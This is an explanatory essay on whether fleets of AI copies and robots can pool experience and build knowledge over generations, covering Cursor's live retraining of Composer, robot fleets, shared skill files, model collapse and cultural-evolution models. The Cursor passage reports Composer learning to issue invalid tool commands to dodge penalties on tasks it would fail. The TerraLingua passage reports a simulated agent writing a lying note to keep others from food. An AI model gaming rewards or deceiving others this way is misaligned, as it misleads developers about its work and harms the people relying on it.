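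In March 2026 Cursor reported doing something similar with Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from users' sessions with the current version. It turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests that the new version hasn't become worse in some unexpected way. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it.

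In a comparison run on real users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they may be enough for a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day.

The signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues found that they needed large batches of sessions to make progress. This makes it harder for the other copies to learn the undocumented setting from one session. If the user in that session was happy with the result, a reward for the whole session makes everything the copy did slightly more likely, including the wrong guesses that came before the right one. Training needs many similar sessions to separate the useful steps from the useless ones.

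Which habits reach the next version also depends on what the rewards measure. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. Both habits came from the fleet's experience and spread to every copy in the same way a useful habit would have.

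Cursor has not separated its users' contribution from everything else that goes into its models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's own programming benchmark, close behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. But Cursor had been relying on models that the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to build on.

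### Robots that pool their attempts

Robot fleets show this more clearly, because researchers can measure the same robots' success before and after they pool their experience. In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues reported in *Learning while Deploying* on a trial of 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. The robots worked on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea, and sent complete attempts to a central computer. The computer trained one shared network on all the attempts and sent the robots an updated version every 50 training steps. People stepped in when a robot needed correcting.

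After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of experience, the average score across the eight tasks was 95%. On the four longest tasks, the network scored 79% after training on data collected earlier and 91% after the live training.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes a larger trial with up to 96 robots. In one task, a robot has to put a phone and four accessories into the right places in a box and close the lid, which takes two to three minutes. People first trained the shared network with demonstrations and corrections until it succeeded 79.2% of the time. From then on, they only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. Training on the robots' own attempts raised success to 98.3%. The researchers measured this on two robots that had contributed no data, so those robots had gained the skill from the others' experience.

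The method uses failures to choose which successes to emphasize in training. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments, usually choosing ten, and trains the network more heavily on what the successful robots did next.

In a test with 16 robots, the full method, which included this selection, reached 86.7%. When the researchers instead chose at random from the same kind of successful attempts, the result was 64.2%, which is worse than before the robots had pooled anything. A fleet can therefore lose ability by learning from successful attempts if they are poorly chosen.

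Both were research trials, and people still had to judge the outcomes. But they show experience passing from some machines to others and improving a physical skill, which is better evidence for this route than Cursor's small percentages.

### Distillation

Distillation starts with a set of prompts. The developer collects the teacher model's answers and trains the student model to give the same ones, penalising it wherever its behaviour differs from the teacher's, as the 2015 thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* explains.

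The student learns more from each example if it can see the teacher's confidence in every possible answer. Suppose a teacher labels a picture 90% "cat", 9% "dog" and 1% "car". The student can learn from those numbers that this particular cat looks a little like a dog, which it couldn't learn from the answer "cat" alone. A student trained only on the teacher's text gets less information from each example, so it needs more examples.

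Hinton compares this with how people learn from one another. Since nobody can copy a teacher's brain, a pupil has to imitate what the teacher says and does, which he calls "slow and painful". An apprentice can at least ask about whatever puzzles her, whereas in the usual form of distillation the developer picks the questions. If no prompt touches on the undocumented setting, the student model will probably never learn about it, even if the teacher knows it well.

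Distillation works between networks of different sizes and designs. Developers often change the design from one version to the next, and a weight change from the old network then can't be applied to the new one. They can still pass the old network's answers, session records and notes to the new one.

Distillation adds no experience of its own, because the teacher must already have information about the setting, but that information could come from a note. A developer could show the teacher the fleet's notes, collect its answers, and train a student to answer the same way without the notes, which would transfer the written knowledge into the student's weights.

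### Notes, skill files and shared code

Copies can also share findings without training. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is usually reading from a separate store of text. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, compares this to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

One user's notes do not help anyone else, so a fleet needs a shared store. Many recent systems build one out of skills, which are written procedures, often with some code, that a copy loads when a task calls for them. The undocumented setting is easy to share this way. A copy adds a line telling others to check the setting when they see a certain error, and the next copy to load the file can avoid the afternoon's work. Later copies receive the exact wording but may not apply it in the right place, and the line takes up part of their limited context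 each time they load it.

*SkillClaw* (2026), a research framework from April, pools session records from many users' assistants and uses them to update a shared set of skills. It argues that one user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix that suits only that user. When many people use the same skill in different circumstances, their sessions show where it works and where it fails. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent proposes the changes, and the system tests them in users' environments before sending them to everyone.

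Pooling whole sessions means handing over private records. *FederatedSkill* (2026) proposes that each user's assistant improve its skills locally and upload only the edits, which the user can read first. It also warns that simply merging everyone's edits produces a general library that serves users with different needs poorly. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) proposes storing each robot skill with the evidence for it, the conditions under which it worked, and the kind of body it requires, since one gripper's way of opening a door may be useless to a robot with a different hand.

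Some of this has reached commercial use. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that a service called SkillMarket turns successful sessions into reusable, tested skills, and that another, SkillHub, lets teams store, evaluate and refine skills in one place. SkillMarket could not yet update skills after release, though this was planned. The paper takes these early deployments as a sign that abilities can compound, but they are mainly evidence that skills can be shared, rather than improved over many rounds. The survey lists problems that can arise as a library grows, including duplicate skills, inconsistent links between skills and the distribution of unsafe ones.

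### Whether notes can replace weight changes

Patel doubts that notes are enough. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. The first tries to play and writes down what she learned, the next reads the notes before trying, and so on. Patel argues that no sequence of notes, however long, would let a later student play well on her first attempt. He thinks the experience has to go into the brain at some point, and that the same holds for many of the skills AIs will need at work.

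Patel is surely right about the saxophone. But real saxophone students can't inherit their teacher's brain either. They learn from advice, demonstrations and years of practice. The students in Patel's line never get to practise, so they are like frozen copies. His example is a good argument that a population needs members who can retain what they learn, but a weaker one against using words to pass on skills, since people have done that for thousands of years, along with demonstrations and a lot of practice.

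The example also depends on the students being beginners. A language model starting work on a company's software has already trained on a lot of code. It is more like a professional saxophonist, who might learn a great deal from a page of notes on an unfamiliar piece. So notes work well when the reader already has the skills but lacks a fact or a procedure, as with the undocumented setting. Fitting a charger into a box is more like learning to play the saxophone, and there the researchers changed the weights.

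*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, argues that better notes would cover most practical needs. After each task, a copy would write a few short memories, which later copies always see, and longer documentation, which they can look up. For a deliberately pessimistic estimate, suppose a model can hold a million tokens of text at once and needs half of that for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the memories fill the other half in 50 days. By then a better model may be available to take over the notes and compress them.

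Current models are not very good at writing notes for other copies, according to the essay, because a copy has to guess what a fresh copy would not know. The essay proposes training them to do it. A developer would let one copy finish a task and write notes, give the notes to new copies working on similar and dissimilar tasks, and reward the whole group's performance, with a small penalty for length. The dissimilar tasks would teach copies to ignore notes that don't apply. The essay describes this as an untested sketch in which general intelligence would still improve only when a new model arrived.

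Changing the weights has its own problems, which strengthen the case for notes. New training tends to overwrite what a network already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit the damage by mixing old data with the new, or by freezing the main network and training a small set of extra weights on top. Transformer likens those extra weights to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can adjust a recipe but not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. It also quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that simply scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

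The case for notes looks strong for office work that mostly consists of facts, preferences and procedures, while the evidence so far favours changing the weights for physical skills and fine judgements of probability. A fleet can also do both, sometimes without anyone planning it. One reader of the essay pointed out that people who publish their documentation on the open web can expect later models to train on it, so each new generation starts out knowing more of it. This is a slow way to share something like a software setting, since the model in the reader's example had knowledge that stopped almost a year before the comment.

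## Test whether knowledge builds up over generations or decays

Knowledge builds up in a fleet only if later generations keep what they receive and improve on it. Researchers who study animals have long argued about how to tell this accumulation from ordinary learning, and their criteria work for AI models with little change.

### What counts as accumulation

Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the many definitions of cumulative culture and found four requirements behind all of them:

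1. An individual or group changes a behaviour or a product, usually through individual learning.
2. Others pick up the change through social learning.
3. The change improves performance.
4. The first three steps repeat, and performance improves again.

Meerkat pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs provided by experimenters, but no meerkat went on to improve the technique, so this case fails the fourth requirement. A fleet whose copies all learned one useful software setting and then stopped improving would fail it too.

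Even homing pigeons meet all four criteria, so these are fairly easy to satisfy. Human technology usually has further features. Later skills depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic. Traditions split, as when people developed both the bow and the spear-thrower, and inventors combine parts from different traditions. People also find new uses for old things, such as the iron hinges that went from castle doors to ships' rudders. An invention can also create new problems to solve, as the car did for makers of rubber tyres. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that these extra features explain human success better than the basic four do. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* similarly distinguishes getting better at using known natural phenomena from learning to use new ones.

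A stricter test requires the result to exceed what one individual could have invented alone. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* reports that an earlier review by Dean and colleagues found no nonhuman species that passed it. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that nobody can properly run this test on people, because participants arrive with a lifetime of culture and an experiment lasts a few hours at most. We can't raise someone in isolation from birth to see what they would invent.

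Researchers can get much closer with AI models by starting two learners from identical weights, letting one inherit from predecessors, and giving the other the same amount of experience on its own. If the learners are language models, both have already absorbed a great deal of human culture, but that gives neither an advantage.

### A controlled test for a fleet

The pigeon experiment is a good template because it controlled for practice. The experimenters kept swapping newcomers into some pairs, while single birds and unchanging pairs made the same trip repeatedly. The pairs that received newcomers ended up with shorter routes than either control group, so practice alone can't explain their improvement.

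For a fleet, a developer would fix the design of the network, the total computing power and the human-made data. Suppose the budget is five million work sessions. The developer could spend it in four ways:

| Condition | How it spends the budget | What it means if the chain does better |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of generations | Five rounds of a million sessions, each with the newest version | |
| Lone learner | One copy works through all five million sessions and learns as it goes | Passing experience on adds something to practice |
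| Single round | The first version works all five million sessions, then the developer trains once | Later versions find things that the first version would have missed |
| Unselected chain | Five rounds, but the developer picks the training sessions at random | Selection matters, and more data alone is not enough |

The budget has to include the computing power used for grading and testing, or the chain gets help that the lone learner lacks. The developer should compare the models on tasks that none of them has worked on, and repeat the whole experiment several times because training involves chance. If the chain beats the lone learner, it passes the stricter test. To meet the fourth basic requirement too, it should still be improving in its third or fourth generation. A chain that levels off may simply have reached the limit of what a network of its size can hold, so the developer would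 want to repeat the test with a larger one.

The steady improvement of commercial models doesn't pass this test. Suppose version 5 of a model scores 60 on a benchmark and version 6 scores 70. If the developer trained version 6 again without the fleet's sessions and it scored 68, the fleet contributed two of the ten points. The other eight came from things like more computing power, a better design, and text and code that people wrote in the meantime. The fleet's two points may disappear in version 7 if the developer starts again with a new network and leaves out the old sessions. The comparison can be hard to set up, because new human data includes people's corrections of earlier models' work.

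Cursor measured its reported gains from live training by comparing a new version with an old one. This comparison shows that one round of learning from users can help, but not that later rounds build on earlier ones.

### Accumulation in small networks

Reinforcement learning researchers have run the controlled test on a small scale. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, state the condition for success as an inequality, given here in a simplified form:

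R<sub>T</sub>(generation G, after generations 1 to G − 1) > R<sub>G·T</sub>(one learner)

R is the score on new problems. The learner on the left has only T steps of its own experience, but it could watch its predecessor, which had watched its own predecessor, and so on. The learner on the right has all G × T steps to itself.

The experiments used three tasks. In one, a learner had to discover and remember a sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing a point for each wrong one. In another, it had to visit goals in the right order on a seven-by-seven grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of it. The third was a version of the travelling salesperson problem in which the learner looked for a short route through a set of cities without being able to see where all of them were.

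The learners saw a predecessor acting in the same environment, at first all the time and then less and less, until they had to act alone. They never received their predecessors' weights or any instructions. In one version of the experiment, the weights stayed frozen and each learner kept its findings in temporary memory, much as a deployed copy does within a session. In the other, each generation trained new weights from a random start.

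The chains outperformed lone learners on all three tasks, averaged over ten repetitions. When the learners trained new weights on the digit task, a chain with a single handover beat a lone learner that trained for the length of five generations. On the travelling salesperson problem, a chain outperformed the equivalent lone learner after two generations but improved much less after that. This meets the stricter test, although some of the gain was short-lived.

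Part of the improvement across generations has little to do with inheritance. A network that trains for a long time on one task tends to settle early on a mediocre strategy and stop exploring, so a new network has an advantage simply because it starts fresh. When Cook and colleagues reset the last two layers of a lone learner's network during training, it did better too. Learners with both resets and predecessors did best, so inheritance also helped. A test on a fleet should include a lone learner with resets as a control, since some developers will retrain from an earlier set of weights anyway.

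The inequality also favors the chain because it counts the experience of only one learner in each generation, even though the experimenters can pick the best member of a generation as the model for the next. A fair test of a fleet would count the work of every copy, including those whose sessions the developer discards.

To prepare learners for the version with frozen weights, Cook and colleagues trained them alongside a demonstrator that made deliberate mistakes. The learners came to rely on copying and later accumulated less if the demonstrator was too accurate, and they never learned to watch others if it was too random. Developers who train a fleet only on polished successes might likewise make it worse at investigating things for itself, though networks this small are weak evidence about large language models.

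### Language models that check one another

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes POLIS, a system closer to fleet retraining. Four different language models, with between one and four billion weights each, work on mathematics problems that the system generates. Each model proposes solutions, and a solution passes only if the other three models all check and accept it. The models then rank the passing solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. Once 1,024 solutions have built up, every model trains on them, and the cycle repeats with problems adjusted to the group's ability.

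The four models gained an average of 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points across three mathematics benchmarks and one benchmark of graduate-level science questions. They scored 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than the best method that lets a model improve by itself. The group's average rose over successive rounds.

Zhuang then removed one part of the system at a time. The full system averaged 54.8%. It averaged 45.5% without the step that trains the weights, 49.6% without the shared memory, and 37.8% without peer checking. The four models had averaged 41.5% at the start, so training on one another's unchecked solutions made them worse.

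The models checked one another without an answer key, so a group can apparently catch enough of its own errors to improve, at least in mathematics and for a limited number of rounds. However, Zhuang does not report giving the isolated models the same amount of computing power, and having three models check every solution uses a lot of it. The lead of 2.9 to 6.5 points may shrink or disappear when computing power is equal. The four models also came from different developers, whereas the copies in a fleet share the same weights and are more likely to miss the same errors.

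### Simulated societies that pass on text

Knowledge can also accumulate outside a model's weights. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world in which language models with frozen weights control 20 characters on a grid. The characters need food, can have offspring, and die after at most 100 time steps. They can also leave notes that outlast them, which others can read, edit or destroy. One note claimed that food was scarce in the south. The private reasoning of the character that wrote it shows that this was a lie to keep others away.

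Over up to 3,000 time steps, the notes formed long lines of descent. In one run, greetings and offers of help developed into proposals for joint projects, then a protocol for sharing energy and eventually a master plan. In the standard condition, the longest lines averaged 175 steps of descent. A control condition, in which characters could write notes but not read any, produced only shallow lines and somewhat simpler notes. The shallow lines were almost inevitable, since descent here means reusing or building on an earlier note. The results also depend on a language model's classification of which notes descended from which.

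Societies that could read notes lasted 1,671 time steps on average, compared with 2,251 for those that couldn't. *TerraLingua* suggests that reading notes put an extra load on the models. When the instructions encouraged creativity, the characters wrote the most notes each but neglected food and offspring, and their societies died out after 108 steps on average, barely one lifetime. If survival is the measure of performance, this world meets the requirement for social learning but not the one for improvement. A fleet could likewise add to a large library of notes for years without getting better at its work.

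*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave its models a clearer goal. One model sees a sick alien's symptoms, and the other knows the treatments. They have to cure the alien by exchanging messages, with only 150 characters per round in the harder setting. Between rounds they can discuss how to communicate better. Under this pressure, some pairs invented codes. One pair of GPT 5.4 models used "@L12gA" as the instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The codes had rules, and the models could often use them to express things they had never said before. Even so, most rounds in the harder setting failed.

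After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one partner with a newcomer. The newcomer could see up to ten rounds of earlier messages and actions, but not the discussions where the original pair agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more history they saw, and they sent messages such as "P7?" to ask about symbols they didn't understand. Some codes passed on far better than others. With a newcomer, the success rate of one pair using GPT 5.4 rose from 84.8% to 97.0%, while that of one pair using Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 93.9% to 54.5%.

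Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, never managed to invent a code, but it learned to use some of those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented. So an AI model can inherit something it could not have produced alone, as the bumblebees did when they learned to open a two-step box. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. But each run had only one replacement, so nobody knows whether a tenth newcomer would inherit a better code than the first did.

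### A proof built from a shared store

The most impressive example so far of AI agents building up knowledge took place within a single project. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, but in prose that takes an expert a long time to check. The agents wrote their proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step.

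According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose researchers helped build the project's platform, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. The platform, Prove2Me, organizes a project as a tree of statements and records which proofs depend on which, so many agents can work on different branches at once. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents can find and use results that others have already proved. Anthropic, which makes Claude, credits this with making the proof simpler.

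The ratchet worked almost perfectly within the Fermat project, because once Lean had accepted a theorem, no agent had to prove it again or worry that it was false. Later theorems depended on earlier ones, which is the first of the extra features that Mesoudi and Thornton associate with human culture. The agents produced about six billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 6,000 times, so no single session could have done the work.

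It is less clear that many agents accomplished more than one agent could have. A single agent with the same store might have written the same proof one theorem at a time over a much longer period, but nobody tested this. The agents' weights also stayed the same, so no new generation of the model inherited anything. The plan closely followed Wiles's proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what machines can now formalize.

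The project is therefore excellent evidence that agents can accumulate results quickly when a reliable checker screens what they add to the store, and weaker evidence that they can decide for themselves what is worth proving. A developer could also train the fleet's next model on all 29,500 theorems without worrying that any of the proofs are wrong.

### How self-training loses knowledge

Most of what a fleet produces has no such guarantee. Developers who train on this output without selection risk model collapse, which chance alone can start.

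Suppose a model gives a rare but correct answer once in every 1,000 responses, and its successor learns from 1,000 of its responses. There is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them contains the answer, in which case the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. Even if every successor perfectly reproduced the frequencies in its training data, only about one in six answers this rare would survive ten generations. Common answers are much less likely to disappear. The Tasmanians may have lost complex tools in a similar way, because in a small population the few people who know a skill can all die without teaching anyone.

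*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) extends the comparison with human culture to linguists' studies of what happens when one person learns an invented language from another, a third learns it from the second, and so on. Each learner makes the language a little more regular. If participants also have to communicate with it, the language becomes orderly and stays expressive. If they only learn it and pass it on, it loses distinctions until many meanings share one word.

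To see whether language models behave the same way, Guo and colleagues ran ten generations with Llama 2 and Mistral, two models with seven billion weights each. In every generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers used them to train the next one. They always started training from the same original weights, so any damage had to travel through the text. One of their measures was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, which was 0.43 in human writing. The results for Llama 2 were:

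| Generation | All passages kept | Best 70% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Without selection, the text became more orderly for three generations and then deteriorated. A developer who stopped after the third would have concluded that self-training was working. This is a good reason to run the controlled test for about ten generations, even if the first few look promising.

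Rarer forms tended to disappear first, as expected if losses occur by chance. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had lost about two thirds of their variety, while the most common quarter had lost only 12%. Rhetorical questions disappeared earlier than plain statements. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the end.

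Selecting passages made a large difference, but only when the criteria were useful. In the right-hand column, a larger model rated each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. When the researchers kept a random 70% of passages instead, the score ended at 0.33, about the same as with no selection. Even the useful filter mostly preserved the language rather than improving it. The score rose to 0.51 and then slipped, and irregular verb forms still declined by 15%, compared with 43% without a filter. These were small models from 2023, so the numbers may not apply to current ones.

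### Why fresh and checked data help

The simplest protection is to keep training on the original human data. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that collapse can be avoided by adding model output to the existing data instead of replacing the data with it. Every generation could then learn the rare answer in the example from the original source, even if the previous generation had lost it. Similarly, a village can relearn a forgotten recipe if somebody wrote it down.

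Training on old data prevents losses but adds nothing new. To add new knowledge, a fleet needs information from outside the model, which can come from testing the model's work. Suppose a model repairs a certain kind of program correctly 30% of the time. If the developer trains the next version on all the attempts, most of the examples are wrong, and there is no reason to expect improvement. If the developer runs the repaired programs and discards the ones that fail, the next version trains on repairs that work. Each test result adds a fact about the program that the model could not reliably supply itself.

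*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for producing new data. It argues that an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. It adds that letting a system act in the world is not enough either, because learners in a small, unchanging environment end up repeating the same actions and stop generating anything new. The paper judged that, as of 2024, innovations in systems of many interacting agents still failed to build on one another. The Fermat project has since changed this in mathematics, where each finished theorem lets the agents attempt others.

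### Whether a fleet would lock in its mistakes

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to the whole idea that AI fleets could accumulate knowledge through retraining. He was responding to a suggestion that a million copies of a future Claude model could each gather a week of experience, which would help train the model's successor a month later. According to that suggestion, an AI doesn't need continual learning, because humanity's long-term progress also came from each generation giving the next a better start.

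Byrnes replied that it makes little difference whether the experience goes into a new model or back into the old one, because either way a model would be learning from its own output. Training on everything it wrote would not make it smarter. A developer could instead let the model think for a long time and train only on its conclusion. Byrnes thought this might work a little, but some conclusions would be wrong, and training would turn them into confident beliefs that lead to further mistakes. He expected the model to get worse in the long run.

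Without any selection, training a language model on its own output can leave it unchanged. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each word with the probability it assigned. If it completes a sentence with "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, then a very large sample of its completions will contain about 70% cats and 30% dogs. A model trained to predict that sample does best by assigning the original probabilities of 70% and 30%.

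This holds for any model. Training on a sample x moves the weights in the direction that makes x more probable, written ∇ log p(x). Averaged over samples from the model itself, the change is

Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0.

The sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. Training on unselected output at this temperature therefore leaves a model unchanged on average. A limited sample still changes the model randomly, which is how it loses rare answers.

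A lower temperature makes the most likely word come up more often. At 0.5, "cat" would come up 84% of the time, and a model trained on that output and sampled at the same temperature would produce it 97% of the time. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in their experiment, the decline started in the second generation instead of the fourth.

These results do not settle Byrnes's main worry, which is about conclusions that somebody has selected. The example of the undocumented software setting shows how a mistake could take hold. Suppose a copy changes the setting just before the failure goes away by itself. The copy reports success, and the report goes into training. Copies of the next version then change the setting whenever they see that error. Sometimes the error goes away by chance, which looks like confirmation, and fewer copies look for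 the real cause. The fall to 37.8% in POLIS without peer checking suggests that this general kind of damage can happen quickly.

Another participant replied that research on model collapse mostly concerns output that nobody has checked against the world. Agents doing real work can run experiments, gather new data and have people review what they produce. In this view, a developer should not train on a million raw records, just as a school should not give a twelve-year-old the lab notebooks of a million graduate students. Scientists turn notebooks into papers, then reviews, then textbooks, and this process removes many of the errors.

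This is a good reply when feedback comes quickly. If changing the setting does not fix the error, a fleet with many customers will soon record thousands of failed attempts. The robots that learned to pack a phone and its accessories could hardly have learned to misjudge whether the lid was closed, since people marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

Byrnes's best counterexample is human mathematics, which people built up over centuries without proof-checking software. He infers that people can create knowledge in an open-ended way that his imagined training loop could not. But mathematicians had critics, and engineers and physicists found out when a result gave wrong answers. Mathematicians also held false beliefs. In the early 1980s, many thought they had a complete proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The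 proof had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, yet mathematics kept advancing in the meantime. A fleet can likewise tolerate false beliefs in its weights if it corrects them faster than it adds new ones.

How soon a developer can tell whether an AI's work was good depends on the kind of work. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes. But if copies of the AI advise companies on ten-year strategies, and the developer retrains every six months, 20 generations will have learned from the first advice before anyone knows whether it was good.

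## Test whether more copies discover more

A developer can add copies to a fleet far more easily than a human population can grow. A fleet of a million might learn a thousand times as fast as a fleet of a thousand, or hardly any faster if the copies mostly make the same discoveries. Anthropologists have argued for more than 20 years about whether larger human populations build better technology.

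### Henrich's model of population size

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) started much of this argument with a simple model. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fall short because they miss a detail or misremember a step. But their attempts vary, and occasionally someone does better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies that person.

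In the model, N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical attempt falls short of the original, and β is how widely the attempts vary. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its average is 0.577β above its peak. The best of N learners is, on average, β ln N above the average learner, where ln is the natural logarithm.

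This is enough to work out how average skill changes in one generation. Learners aim for the best person, who is β ln N above the current average. A typical attempt lands α below that target, but the long tail of lucky attempts raises the average attempt by 0.577β. So

change in average skill = β ln N − α + 0.577β = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Suppose we score bowmakers in points, with α = 7 and β = 1. Average skill stays the same if ln N = 7 − 0.577 = 6.423, so N is about 616. With fewer learners, the bows get worse every generation, even though everyone copies the best bowmaker.

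| Learners | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 |
| 616 | 0 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 |
| 4,000 | +1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | +7.4 |

Every doubling of the population adds 0.69 points, so going from 1,000 learners to a million adds only as much as going from one learner to 1,000.

The break-even population depends on the ratio of α to β. At a ratio of 5, about 83 learners are enough to keep a skill going, but at a ratio of 8 it takes about 1,670. Skills that are hard to copy need more learners. Variety among learners also matters in the formula, which is important for AI. If all learners make the same mistake, none of them beats the original, however many there are.

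### Tasmania and its critics

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Tasmanians had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites around the same time.

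Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 relevant learners out of about 4,000 people, because men and women did different work and children and old people rarely took up new skills. In the bow example, a population of that size could keep a skill with a ratio of 7 but would gradually lose one with a ratio of 8. This might explain why the Tasmanians slightly improved their stone tools while losing tools that were harder to make. Even if a clever person reinvented a lost tool, it would disappear again because there would be too few later learners to keep up the standard.

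A harsh climate does not explain the pattern well. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania, yet its people hunted with bows, seal nets and barbed spears. They stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the Tasmanian evidence. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artifact we know the Tasmanians stopped making. Bone points are easy to make, requiring little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. If the model were right, they should have stopped making canoes before they stopped making bone points.

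One objection to the model is that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents. If everyone learns only from parents, or only copies whatever is most common, a larger population has no reliable advantage.

*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, points out that the 2004 paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by p. With p at 0.1, skills improve or decline a tenth as fast, but the break-even population is still 616. The reply also cites evidence that people first learn from their parents and then update their skills by learning from whoever is noticeably better. Aka boys in central Africa, for instance, learn hunting from great elephant hunters.

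The reply is convincing about the model but does little to support the Tasmanian example, which it left for a separate paper. Tasmania is a single case with a patchy record, and it now looks like weak evidence.

### Toolkits on islands and elsewhere

Comparing many populations gives better evidence than studying one. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfishing tools that ten Pacific island groups used around the time of early European contact. They counted each group's tools and the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

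*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same relationship in 40 groups of farmers and herders. Mark Collard, its lead author, co-wrote the critique of the model three years later. By the critics' count, only two of eight suitable studies had found an effect of population size, and four of the others had linked complex tools only to measures of environmental risk. People may need better tools to avoid going hungry where food supplies are unreliable.

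Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used the wrong N, because they took a census of one group when the model's N is everyone who shares information. If a band of 200 people regularly meets its neighbours, its members may be learning from thousands. Islands are a better place to test the model because the sea makes it easier to tell who was in contact with whom. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can explain away a negative result by saying the real N was different.

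Vaesen and colleagues raise specialisation as another problem with the positive studies. A large society can support full-time blacksmiths, who make better tools because they practise more. A larger population then produces better technology without anyone copying the best of a larger crowd. AI copies gain little from specialisation, because every copy already has all the model's skills.

### Experiments with groups of different sizes

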